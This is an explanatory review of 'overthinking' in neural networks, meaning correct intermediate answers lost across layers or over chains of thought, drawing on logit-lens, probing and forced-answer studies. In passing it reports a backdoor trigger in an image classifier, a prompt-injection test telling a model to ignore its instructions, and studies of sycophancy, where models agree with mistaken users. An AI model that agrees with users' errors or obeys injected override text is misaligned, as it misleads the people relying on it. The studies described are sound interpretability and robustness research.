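# Overthinking across layers and overthinking in chains of thought

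## Two processes called overthinking

Overthinking is a failure in which a neural network reaches a correct answer but keeps computing. The extra computation may be merely wasted, or it may replace the correct answer with a wrong one. In language models, the term refers to two separate processes. The first occurs across the network's layers as it produces a single word, and the second occurs over the course of the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

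Either kind of overthinking can lead a model to answer a food chain question incorrectly. If gulls eat herring and herring eat krill, which population shrinks when the gulls disappear? The herring multiply and eat more krill, so the answer is krill. *Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reached krill on a question like this, kept writing, and ended on herring, although it wrote in its explanation that herring would increase.

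A model that has to answer at once, in one word, may score krill above herring halfway through its layers but reverse that order by the last layer, so the user reads herring. The gulls are only an illustration, but related errors occur in real models. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, asked models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families factual questions and found that in a substantial fraction of the wrong answers, the middle layers still held readable evidence for the correct word. Their test required only that the correct word outscore up to eight other answers of the same kind, which is easier than ranking first in the whole vocabulary.

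### Layers, tokens and the grid they form

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends that vector through a stack of layers. GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, has 96 of them. Within each layer, an attention step brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP then transforms the result at each position separately. If x(l) is a token's vector on entry to layer l, the layer computes, in the account of DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*:

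u = x(l) + Attention(x(l) and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x(l+1) = u + MLP(u)

The plus signs mean that each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it. The running total is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) define it as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all previous layers, and point out that whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer deletes it. A lead for krill at layer 40 can therefore disappear because a later layer subtracts the support for krill, or because later layers leave that support alone and add more for herring.

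After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix, which yields a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. The whole trip from input to next-token prediction is one forward pass. Nothing prevents a researcher from applying the output matrix earlier, and the method called the logit lens does just that. It takes the residual stream h(l) after layer l and computes

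scores(l) = W · LayerNorm(h(l))

where W is the output matrix and LayerNorm is the rescaling step that normally comes before it. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, read middle layers in this way when they applied the term overthinking, which they took from work on image classifiers, to language models.

The model repeats the forward pass for each token it writes. It picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the same layers again for the next position. A chain of thought is text that a model writes this way before its final answer. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng et al., 2025) reports that the practice started as an extension of prompting and became the norm once developers used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, which encouraged models to write chains that led to them. Models trained this way, such as DeepSeek-R1, are called reasoning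 models.

DeLise and Cromelin draw the two kinds of repetition as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. A chain of T tokens in a model of L layers fills T × L cells, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning in a 96-layer model take 96,000 layer computations. Layer-wise overthinking happens up a single column, while chain-of-thought overthinking happens from left to right across many columns.

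*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes two channels that carry information between the columns of this grid. Through attention, each layer of a later column can read what the layer below it produced in earlier columns, so information travels to the right and up. Information gets back down only through the chosen token, which enters at the bottom of the next column and carries at most about 17 bits when the vocabulary holds 100,000 tokens. Suppose that krill leads after layer 60 and herring leads at the top. The text then contains herring, and the first 60 layers of every later column cannot read krill's earlier lead, though higher layers still can through attention.

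### One notation for both

Let y be the correct answer to a question, and let a(1), a(2), …, a(N) be the answers that a researcher reads off at successive points of the computation, where a(N) is the model's final answer. Across layers, a(i) is the option with the highest score at layer i, and N equals L, the number of layers. In a chain of thought, a(i) is the forced answer at point i, which the researcher gets by cutting the text there and making the model answer immediately. The first point can be the empty chain, since some questions need no written reasoning. The model needs at least one forward pass to produce each forced answer, so each forced answer also has its own sequence of answers across layers.

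The model overthinks if a(i) = y for some i before N. Overthinking is wasteful if a(N) = y and harmful if a(N) ≠ y. For example, if y is krill, the sequence herring, krill, krill, krill is wasteful, and the sequence herring, krill, krill, herring is harmful.

Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2019), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, drew this distinction for image classifiers, using small extra classifiers attached along the network to read its intermediate answers. They call the computation wasted on superfluous layers the wasteful effect, and the case a(i) = y ≠ a(N) the destructive effect. Seven years later, and without citing them, Caldarella and colleagues used the same pair of conditions to define verbose and harmful overthinking in chains of thought, where i indexes the line breaks in the model's reasoning. The terms differ slightly in that verbose and harmful overthinking exclude each other, while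 a single input can show both the wasteful and the destructive effect, because a network that reaches the right answer and then loses it has also wasted its later layers.

Both papers also calculate the accuracy the model would have if it stopped at the first correct answer. Kaya and colleagues call the result cumulative accuracy, and Caldarella and colleagues call the strategy optimal length. Stopping there requires knowing y, so this oracle gives an upper bound on accuracy but is not a usable method. The bound exceeds ordinary accuracy by exactly the share of questions with harmful overthinking, because those are the questions on which some a(i) is correct and a(N) is not.

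Figures from the two literatures need care to compare because their denominators vary. Kaya and colleagues state their headline figure as a share of the network's errors, while Caldarella and colleagues count harmful cases as a share of all questions. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and reaches the right answer on 10 of the others before losing it, its harmful rate is 10% of all questions or 25% of errors.

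Halawi and colleagues test for overthinking across whole datasets instead of single questions. By their test, a model overthinks when it is more accurate at some middle layer than at the last layer. If layer 16 is right on 60 questions out of 100 and the last layer on 50, the later layers lost at least 10 correct answers, and more if they also corrected some errors. Harmful overthinking can also occur without a drop in accuracy. If the later layers lose 10 correct answers but gain 20, overall accuracy rises despite the 10 losses.

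The question-by-question definition is broad because it requires only one correct a(i), however brief. The sequence krill, herring, herring, krill counts as wasteful, even though stopping at the second point would have given the wrong answer. A lucky guess also counts as much as a worked-out answer.

### Overthinking as mere length

Much of the literature on reasoning models uses the word more loosely, for output that is long, repetitive or uses a lot of compute. Caldarella and colleagues say that earlier work largely treated overthinking as an efficiency problem. *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) illustrates overthinking with an unmodified model's reasoning about a trivial question, the value of 1 raised to the power 2^235,423,523. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), discusses overthinking in terms of excessive deliberation and unproductive cycles.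 Both descriptions apply whether or not the model had the right answer before the end.

Some measurements are closer to the definition but still count something else. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) finds the earliest step at which a trial answer matches the model's final answer, right or wrong, and classes all later tokens as redundant. These make up 41–52% of the reasoning tokens across five models. In the notation above, this step is the first i with a(i) = a(N), which does not involve y. This is a reasonable measure of wasted text, but it misclassifies the harmful case. When a model switches from krill to herring, and herring had not come up before, the first match with the final answer comes at the switch, so the tokens that led the model away from the right answer count as productive.

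*ROM* (2026) uses y to place a boundary at the end of the first correct solution. It labels every later token overthinking, so wasteful and harmful continuations get the same label.

Other papers use different names and criteria for harmful overthinking in chains. *ThinkBrake* (2025) calls a trajectory recoverable if forcing the model to stop at some sentence boundary gives the correct answer but the full chain ends in a wrong one. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) has GPT-5 read each failed chain and classifies the error as overthinking if the correct answer appears anywhere in the text but isn't the final answer. These criteria can classify the same chain differently, because a model may be able to give the correct answer when forced to stop, even if its chain hasn't stated it yet.

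### Where the two processes differ

The shared notation hides four differences in how the answers come about.

| | Across layers | Across a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | Fixed by the architecture | Set by the model as it writes |
| Weights | Different at each layer | The same at each token |
| What one step hands to the next | A continuous vector | A sampled token that later steps read again, alongside the stored states of earlier tokens |
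| Intermediate answers | Training never asks a middle layer for one | The text can state one outright |

A conventional forward pass uses the same amount of computation on every input and has no point at which the model could stop early, so developers who want early stopping have to add one. A reasoning model can already stop early, because it ends its reasoning by producing a marker token. When it continues past a correct answer, part of the failure is that it didn't produce that token sooner.

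Because each layer has its own weights, researchers can look for the ones that contribute to a late reversal. Halawi and colleagues traced part of such a reversal to particular attention heads in the later layers. The 900th token of a chain has no weights of its own. The same layers produced both krill and herring, so the change must come from the text that accumulated between the two answers or from chance in sampling.

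Sampling matters because a token carries much less information than the vector behind it. Zhu and colleagues put a token at about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at about 40,960. The vector can represent both krill and herring at different strengths, but sampling a token selects only one of them. An ordinary language model cannot delete a word it has written, so when a chain states krill and ends on herring, the right answer remains in the text and can still influence every later token, whereas a later layer can erase the right answer from the residual stream. Sampling is also random, so a second chain on the same question may keep krill, while a second forward pass on the same text repeats the same layer-wise answers.

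The last difference affects how strong an intermediate answer is as evidence. Standard training compares only the last layer's prediction with the actual next token, so a middle layer's vector serves as input to later layers, and a researcher must convert it into an answer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens, one method for doing this, fails to produce plausible predictions for the models BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where the lens seems to work, layers may represent the same feature differently, which makes its output hard to interpret.

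A chain that contains the word "krill" can be read without such decoding. Forced answers are harder to interpret. Caldarella and colleagues end each cut chain with a sentence saying that the model has suddenly found the answer to the whole problem. The model did not write that sentence, and training that rewards correct final answers does not directly train it to be right at every line break.

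## How later layers replace a correct answer

Each layer adds to the residual stream h(l), so the effect of the later layers on an answer is a sum. Let d(k) be the vector that layer k adds at the last position. In a model with L layers, the stream at the top is

h(L) = h(l) + d(l+1) + d(l+2) + … + d(L)

At layer l, the logit lens gives each token t a score, called a logit, of w(t) · LayerNorm(h(l)), where w(t) is t's row of the output matrix. Without the LayerNorm step, the final logit of t would be its logit at layer l plus w(t) · d(k) for each later layer k.

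Suppose the vocabulary contains only "krill" and "herring", and layer 60 gives krill a logit of 5 and herring a logit of 3. The model converts logits into probabilities by raising e to each one and dividing by the total, so krill has a probability of e^5 / (e^5 + e^3), or 88%. The later layers then add 4 to herring's logit and nothing to krill's. The logits are now 5 for krill and 7 for herring, so krill's probability falls to 12%, although everything that supported krill at layer 60 is still in the stream.

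The later layers could also have subtracted 4 from krill and left herring unchanged. That gives logits of 1 and 3, and krill again ends at 12%. The two cases have the same probabilities and the same difference between the two logits. The literature on late reversals mostly reports accuracies, probabilities or logit differences, so when it describes a layer as "suppressing" the right answer, the layer may only have added support for a wrong one.

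LayerNorm divides the stream by a measure of its overall size, which usually grows as layers add to it. If the size doubles, a contribution of 5 to krill that later layers leave unchanged counts as 2.5. Earlier contributions to herring shrink by the same factor, so the rescaling narrows krill's lead but doesn't reverse it.

### Ordinary photographs and a planted trigger

Kaya and colleagues measured harmful overthinking in image classifiers in 2019. The layers of these networks produce outputs of different shapes, so the final classifier can't read a middle layer. They therefore attached six small classifiers to each network, after about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its computation. They froze the network's weights and trained only the small classifiers, which left the network's final answers unchanged.

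The main test case was VGG-16, a standard image network, on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 categories. Predictions were read from six small classifiers at earlier stages and from the last layer. The last layer classified 59% of the images correctly, but at least one of the seven readings was correct for 75%. The 16-point difference is the harmful share, which makes up 39% of the network's errors. These errors were spread across the stages. Of every 100 images, the last layer misclassified 3 that the first small classifier had got right, 4 that the second was the first to get right, and 3, 2, 3 and 1 for the remaining four. Seven readings also give seven chances to be right by luck, so 75% overstates the network's ability to recognize the images.

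Harmful overthinking also occurs in VGG-16, which has no residual stream. Each of its layers replaces the previous output instead of adding to it, so the effect doesn't depend on the running sum that language models use.

Kaya and colleagues looked at 46 images that only the first small classifier got right, and made heat maps of the regions that influenced each prediction. On a photograph of a banana, the first classifier relied on the overall shape, while the last layer relied on details such as the exposed tip and predicted "ice cream". Based on a few selected photographs, they hypothesize that later layers pick up fine details that are irrelevant to the category or belong to a second object in the picture.

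In a second experiment, the researchers knew what caused the later layers' errors. They used a network with a backdoor, meaning that someone had trained it to answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of the image. On images with the square, the fourth small classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38%, and the final layer 12%. The square had little effect until more than halfway through the computation, which is why an early exit weakened the attack.

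### False examples in the prompt

Halawi and colleagues put the misleading cue in the text. Before the question, a few-shot prompt shows a language model several solved examples, such as film reviews that are each labelled "positive" or "negative". One version of their prompts had correct labels, and the other had permuted labels, so that every positive review was labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive". They tested 11 models, three of them instruction-tuned, on 14 text classification datasets, with up to 40 examples per prompt.

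False labels lowered accuracy, generally by more as the number of examples grew. The models were copying the false rule, not just making random errors. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, chose the false rule's label about twice as often after 40 examples as at the start.

The researchers then read every layer with the logit lens. In the early layers, accuracy was about the same whether the labels were true or false. Beyond a certain depth, it rose with true labels and fell with false ones. Halawi and colleagues call this depth the critical layer and locate it where the gap in accuracy first reaches half its final size. It lay between layers 13 and 14 for all but two datasets in GPT-J, and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B.

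To find which part of the model causes the fall in accuracy, the researchers switched off parts of the late layers and measured accuracy again. The late layers were those after layer 16 in GPT-J, layer 30 in GPT2-XL and layer 32 in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX.

| Average accuracy over 14 datasets (%) | Full model | Without late layers | Without late attention heads | Without late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
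| GPT-J, permuted labels | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT2-XL, permuted labels | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT-NeoX, permuted labels | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-J, correct labels | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |

In GPT-J, removing just the late attention heads recovered almost as much accuracy as removing whole layers, while removing just the MLPs recovered almost none. The late attention heads therefore caused most of the loss that removing layers could reverse. Some of the loss remained even without the late layers, since GPT-J still scored 16 points lower with false labels than with true ones, compared with 28 points lower in the full model.

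The effect nearly vanishes in GPT-NeoX. Removing its late layers raised accuracy by 0.9 points, less than one standard error, and removing only its late attention heads lowered accuracy slightly. Cutting the model after layer 27 beat the full model on 14 of 16 datasets, so the cut probably does help, but that count doesn't measure how much. GPT-NeoX is also the largest of the three models. Halawi and colleagues say that model size doesn't seem to affect overthinking, but the evidence for a strong effect through attention comes mainly from GPT-J.

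### How a false induction head works

An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it. Halawi and colleagues propose that a looser version causes much of the damage. It matches categories instead of exact words, and they call it a false induction head because it copies false labels. On their toy task, which asks a model to sort words into vegetables, sports and animals, it works as follows:

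1. The prompt lists tomato, garlic and kale, each with the false label "sport", among other mislabelled words. It ends with "beet" and leaves the label blank.
2. By the middle layers, the vectors hold enough information about category for the head to match beet with the earlier vegetables.
3. The head, working at the last position, attends to the labels that followed those vegetables.
4. It adds a vector to the residual stream that raises the score of "sport". If several such heads add more to "sport" than "plant/vegetable" was ahead by, the model answers "sport".

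To find these heads, the researchers scored each one by where it directs its attention from the final input. Their prefix-matching score is

PM = A(same) − A(other) / (number of labels − 1)

where A(same) is the attention on the labels of examples in the same class as the input, and A(other) is the attention on all other labels. A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of vegetables and 0.1 on the rest, with three possible labels, scores 0.6 − 0.1/2 = 0.55. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a balanced set of labels scores zero. In GPT-J, GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX alike, the scores stayed low in early layers and rose around the critical layers.

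They then zeroed the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of all its heads. The accuracy gap between true and false labels shrank by 38.9% on average across the 14 datasets, while accuracy with true labels fell by only 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely helped. They had picked the heads using only the toy task, so the result on 14 other datasets is good evidence that the heads do something general. The gap shrank less for other kinds of bad labels, by 31% when labels were random and 15% when half of them were correct.

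The heads also shift the output in the predicted direction, towards the false label. When the researchers applied the logit lens to each head's output separately, the false label scored an average of 6.5 logits higher than the true one for the five heads, compared with a difference of roughly zero for random heads. This calculation rescales each output before scoring it, so the 6.5 figure shows the direction of the heads' effect but not its size in the running model.

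Removing the heads left about 60% of the gap. Halawi and colleagues may have missed other components that copy false labels. They also point out that zero can be an abnormal output for a head, in which case setting the head's output to zero disrupts the layers above and hides part of the benefit of removing it.

### When every example has the same label

A prompt can lead a model away from the right answer even without a false rule. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave models eight examples that all had the same label, such as "cat", followed by a description of a dog. Six models of up to 8 billion parameters ranked "dog" above "cat" on at most 12% of these items. When the examples had a balanced mix of labels, the models ranked the right answer higher on 51–86% of items.

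Liu applied the logit lens to the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B. Despite the eight "cat" labels, the model ranked "dog" above "cat" on about 100% of the dog items between layers 9 and 11, but on 0% by layer 14. No other case shows such a complete reversal. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overwrites it.

Two details weaken that conclusion. With balanced labels, accuracy also fell from about 100% in the same middle layers to 49% at the end, so about half of the drop happens without one-sided labels. Liu also scored only items whose right answer was "dog". A middle layer that predicted "dog" for every input would score 100% on them, which could explain part of the peak.

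Liu also ran a test that doesn't depend on the lens. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies internal values from one run into the other and checks whether the answer changes. Liu copied the output of attention layers from a run with balanced labels into a run with uniform ones:

- In Pythia-1B, copying three layers (7, 10 and 11 of 16) raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431. Its probability in the balanced run was 0.443, so the patch recovered 98% of the difference. Copying the MLP outputs at layer 7 or layer 11 recovered 6% or less.
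- In Llama-3.2-1B, the best three layers recovered 42% and the best five 89%. No single layer recovered more than 7%.

These results are consistent with Halawi and colleagues' claim that attention carries the influence of the labels. They don't show that the model had a right answer earlier and lost it, because the patch brings in information from a prompt with better examples. Three of the five Llama layers (7, 9 and 10) also come before the drop that the lens detected.

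Removing heads worked less well here than in GPT-J. Copying four of Pythia's 128 heads from the balanced run recovered 88% of the difference. But when Liu zeroed the two heads that pushed hardest towards "cat", the probability of "dog" stayed near zero, and accuracy with balanced labels got worse. The labels influence the output through several routes, so blocking one leaves the others open.

In another test, Liu replaced the labels with a mix of five nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". Four models put 42–67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog". Liu argues that heads that copy a single misleading label can't explain this, because no label dominates. However, an attention head takes a weighted average over positions, so a head that attends to all eight labels could still copy a blend of them into the residual stream. Liu describes the finding as consistent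 with a generalised induction mechanism of this kind.

The position of the labels also matters. One correctly labelled example raised accuracy from 0% to 100% when it was placed just before the question, but had no effect when it was placed first.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The prompt again contains a wrong answer that competes with the right one, this time as the user's opinion. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) asked models trivia questions in the form "I believe the answer is X. Am I correct?" and looked for a late reversal in three of the models.

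At each layer, Pandey used the logit lens to score the model's answer token against its opposite. Pandey took the average score over trials where the model ended up disagreeing with the mistaken user and subtracted the average over trials where it ended up agreeing. In Gemma-2-2B, this difference peaked at 20.1 in layer 19 of 26 and fell to 8.9 by the end. In Mistral-7B, it peaked at 6.6 in layer 30 of 32 and fell to 3.5. In Llama-3.1-70B, it peaked only at the last layer, at 1.9.

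Pandey interprets the first two curves as showing that the model detects the error and then overrides the detection. The measure doesn't quite establish this, because it tracks only the difference between two groups of trials. Suppose the disagreeing trials average +12 and the agreeing trials −8 at the peak, and +5 and −4 at the end. The difference falls from 20 to 9, even though the agreeing trials favour agreement on average at both points. Showing that the model lost a correct answer would require agreeing trials in which it favoured disagreement at a middle layer.

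Other evidence from Pandey supports the first half of the claim, that the models register the error. Thirteen attention heads in Gemma-2-2B responded strongly both to false statements on their own and to false opinions from users. When Pandey silenced them, the model's rate of agreement with mistaken users rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on plain true-or-false questions barely changed, from 69% to 70%. These heads therefore reduce Gemma's agreement with mistaken users. Silencing the equivalent heads in Qwen3-8B had the opposite effect, cutting agreement by 61 points from 100%.

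Llama-3.1-70B agreed with mistaken users 39% of the time but had no late peak, so a model can be sycophantic without one in this measure. Pandey suggests that larger models spread the override over many layers. However, the comparison covers three models from three families, and only one is large, so it can't separate the effect of size from other differences.

A study of a smaller Llama found no lost answer either. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, put a wrong opinion before multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of 57 academic subjects. Seven models then chose the user's wrong option 64% of the time on average. The researchers tracked each option x through the layers with a score based on the logit lens:

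DS(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

The score is 1 when x ranks first among the four options and 0 when it ranks last. It suits the question better than Pandey's difference because it tracks the right answer directly.

Llama-3.1-8B came to favour the right option from about layers 16–19 when the prompt contained no opinion, but turned towards the user's option at about the same depth when it contained one. Wang and colleagues write that, with an opinion in the prompt, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". They call the result an override of learned knowledge because they compare it with the same question asked without an opinion. Within a single forward pass, the later layers had little to overwrite on average, though the right option may have led for a while on individual questions.

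In the krill and herring example, sycophancy can therefore take two forms. The model may favour krill at layer 20 but switch to herring by the last layer, which is harmful overthinking. Or the user's mention of herring may keep the model from favouring krill at any layer, which is not overthinking. The user sees the same wrong answer in both cases.

### Counting letters

Later layers can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one that nothing in the prompt suggests. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%. Models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families did little better. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered "1" whatever the word was, while the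 Llama models spread their answers almost evenly among 1, 2 and 3.

The information needed for the right answer was still present. Datta and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the count from a layer's vector. At the last token of the word, the probes were right more than 80% of the time in most layers, including on words left out of their training data. They could recover the count whether or not the model went on to answer correctly.

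Some of this information was lost before the model answered. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts its answer, stayed below 80% accuracy. No attention head specialised in moving the count there from the word. Many heads each moved a small amount of information, which Datta and colleagues suggest may leave the final position with an incomplete count.

They then used the logit lens on about 100 wrong answers to find where the gap between the chosen count and the right count widened. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the late increase came from the last layer's MLP, which added 7.5 percentage points, while that layer's attention heads added 0.2. In Qwen2.5-3B, the increase was spread across several components. The last attention heads added 9 points, the last MLP added 8, and the MLP one layer earlier added 4. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and instruction-tuned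 versions showed the same pattern.

Datta and colleagues describe these components as suppressing the right answer. They measure the probability of the chosen count minus that of the right one, and they note that this difference rises whether the right answer loses support or the wrong one gains it. Similarly, a gap of 2 between logits could come from logits of 1 and 3 or from logits of 5 and 7.

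The right count may also never have been ahead, since a gap that widens in the last layers could have favoured the wrong count all along. The strongest evidence for a correct intermediate answer comes from probes, but a probe learns its own way of reading the vector, which may differ from how the model's output matrix reads it. Letter counting is a large-scale case of harmful overthinking if a probe's reading counts as an intermediate answer. If only the logit lens counts, the results show a late shift towards the wrong answer, but not that later layers replaced a right one.

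### Where the competing answer comes from

In most of these cases, the input contains a cue that favors a wrong answer: a white square in the backdoored network, a false or repeated label in the few-shot prompts, and an opinion in the sycophancy tests. Halawi and colleagues found the same pattern in a preliminary test of prompt injection, in which they told GPT-NeoX to ignore its instructions and output "NONE". Exiting at layer 20 gave better answers than running the full model.

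In a language model, only attention moves information between positions. A rival of this kind, such as the word "sport", appears earlier in the prompt, so attention has to move it to the last position, where the model answers. This explains why removing GPT-J's late MLPs achieved so little. A default answer such as "1" doesn't have to come from earlier positions, because a model can store it in its weights and an MLP can add it at the last position. Llama-3.2-3B fits this division well, but Qwen2.5-3B fits it only in part, because its attention heads pushed towards "1" as much as its last MLP did.

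The route through attention may also explain why false labels take effect only in later layers. To copy a similar example's label, a head needs vectors that already identify the examples' categories, and these take several layers to build. Halawi and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the model doesn't encode whether an example's label is correct until the critical layers. When all the labels are the same, the head doesn't have to match examples by category, so the labels can influence the model sooner. In Liu's test of Llama-3.2-1B, the runs with uniform and balanced labels began to differ at layer 3, although "dog" kept its lead until layer 11.

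Some of these wrong answers are good next-token predictions. In a text that has labelled every vegetable "sport", the most likely next label for a beet is "sport". Halawi and colleagues raise the possibility that the training objective conflicts with the task. Liu notes that eight identical labels can count as strong evidence that the task always has the same answer. On this view, the late layers are predicting the next token as they were trained to, and the answer is an error only because the researcher wanted the true category.

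A similar defence works for some of the counting errors. Most letters that appear in an English word appear only once, so "1" is a sensible guess for a model that can't use the count. The guess fails in the experiment because Datta and colleagues balanced the answers. This defence doesn't explain the errors of the Llama models, which didn't favour any particular count and still gave the right one only about a third of the time.

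Halawi and colleagues also report that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on a majority of datasets even when all the examples in the prompt were correct. Their averages for cutting the late layers, starting somewhat deeper than the critical layer, give this claim little support. With correct labels, the cut changed accuracy from 54.2% to 53.7% in GPT2-XL, from 65.5% to 64.0% in GPT-J and from 61.7% to 62.2% in GPT-NeoX, all changes of about one standard error or less. The clearest late reversals in language models are still those in which the prompt supplies the wrong answer.

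## How further reasoning replaces a correct answer

In most of the clear reversals across layers, the prompt contains the wrong answer, but in a chain of thought the model can write the misleading statement itself. Caldarella and colleagues describe a model asked how many bricks are missing from a wall in a picture. Partway through its reasoning, its forced answer is 6, which is correct. It then falsely writes that two bricks are missing on the right side, and ends on 5. The arithmetic after that statement is consistent, so the error comes entirely from one misread detail.

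A single false statement can do lasting damage because the model chooses every later token from

P(next token | question, picture, all text so far)

The model can't delete the claim about the right side, so the claim influences later predictions just as the question does, even if the model looks at the picture again and writes a correction. The model may never have written down the 6, and in that case the text contains the false claim but not the answer it displaced.

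### Forcing an answer at every line

Caldarella and colleagues find these lost answers as follows:

1. The model writes a full chain of thought and a final answer in the normal way.
2. The researchers split the chain at its line breaks. Each piece counts as one step.
3. They take the text up to each break, starting with no text at all, and add a fixed ending, which consists of the sentence about suddenly having the answer, the heading "Final Answer" and an open box for the result. The model's most natural continuation is then the answer itself.
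4. A second, smaller model extracts the answer from the output, and the researchers compare it with the correct one.
5. The earliest cut that gives the correct answer is the first correct prefix. If there is one and the full chain still ends on a wrong answer, the question counts as harmful overthinking.

A chain of 126 lines therefore takes 127 forced answers. None of them affects the chain, because the model has already finished writing it and each forced answer starts from a saved copy of the text.

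The invented ending could affect the results, so the researchers repeated the procedure with one model on one benchmark, using three random seeds, a reworded ending and a different extraction model. The questions kept much the same order when ranked by how early the model first got them right. Rewording the ending changed the order more than using a different seed did. The check covers where the first correct answer appears and whether the last answer is correct, but it doesn't directly test how the share of harmful cases varies with the wording.

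### How often models lose the right answer

Two of the models, Qwen3 and InternS1, answered text-only questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science, and AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

| Share of questions (%) | Correct with no reasoning | Correct after full chain | Correct with oracle stopping | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 | 22.1 |
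| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 | 33.3 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 33.3 |

On GPQA, Qwen3 got 44.2% of the questions wrong, and on half of those it had given the right answer at some earlier line. InternS1 had done the same on 57% of its errors. A chain of over 100 lines gives a model over 100 chances to hit the right option by luck, so these figures are upper bounds on how often a model had really solved the problem.

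Both models still did far better with the chains than without them, but the useful part was often short. Oracle stopping cut Qwen3's chains on GPQA from an average of 126 lines to 29.

The AIME figures deserve less weight because they may rest on very few problems. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, according to *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), so a single run over the whole competition can't produce a score of 25.0%, which would be 7.5 problems. Qwen3's percentages are all multiples of 1/12 and InternS1's are all multiples of 1/18, so the smallest samples that fit are 12 and 18 problems. Averages over two full runs for Qwen3 and three for InternS1 would also fit. Caldarella and colleagues don't state how many problems they used. If Qwen3's sample was 12 problems, its harmful rate of 33.3% rests on four of them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to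 61%.

The GPQA sample is also uncertain. Liao and colleagues report that GPQA Diamond, a widely used subset, has 198 questions. In a single run on those questions, 110 correct answers would be 55.6% and 111 would be 56.1%, so Qwen3's 55.8% must come from a different number of questions or from several runs.

The evidence from models that also read images is broader. Caldarella and colleagues tested five of them on six benchmarks averaging about 1,000 questions each. The harmful rate ranged from 3.9% of questions, for DualMind-VLM on the diagrams of AI2D, to 26.3%, for ThinkLite-VL on the mathematics problems of MathVision. Much of this spread reflects how hard the benchmarks are, because a model that makes few errors can't have many harmful ones. As a share of each model's errors, harmful cases ranged only from 20% to 44%. For the image classifier VGG-16, which lost correct answers across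 its layers, the share was 39%, although it had only seven chances to be right on each image.

Some of these models gained very little from their reasoning. R1-VL scored 26.0% on MathVision when it answered at once and 26.6% after an average of 45 lines. Oracle stopping would have scored 50.0%, so the reasoning led the model to right answers on many questions and away from them on nearly as many others. ThinkLite-VL did slightly worse with reasoning on VMCBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, scoring 75.7% without a chain and 75.1% with one.

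How often a model abandons a correct answer also varies with the format of the question. Among questions that a model answered correctly at some point, the final answer was wrong for 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of open-ended ones. Caldarella and colleagues suggest that a fixed list of options keeps the model from drifting into new interpretations, as it can with an open-ended question. But the two groups contain different questions, so the open-ended ones may simply be harder.

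### The mistakes that follow a right answer

To find out what turned the models' correct answers into wrong ones, Caldarella and colleagues collected 4,842 harmful chains from the image benchmarks. In each chain, they found the last line at which the forced answer was still right. They then gave a judge model, Qwen3.6-35B, both the text up to that line and the full chain, and had it classify the mistake that the later text introduced.

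It could choose from three labels. A visual error is a misreading of the picture, as with the bricks. A calculation error is a slip in arithmetic or algebra, or a wrong choice of formula. A logical error is any other failure of reasoning, such as a contradiction or a change of answer without new evidence.

Calculation errors were the rarest overall, making up at most 21% of the harmful chains in any of the 30 pairings of model and benchmark. Visual errors made up as much as 74% (ThinkLite-VL on MathVision) and logical errors as much as 71% (R1-VL on MathVerse, another mathematics benchmark).

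The examples include different kinds of mistakes. In a geometry problem, a model had the correct angle of 65°, then wrote that 2x = 23° and concluded that x = 61°. This is a slip, since half of 23 is 11.5. In the question about gulls, the switch from krill to herring counts as a logical error because the answer contradicts the model's explanation.

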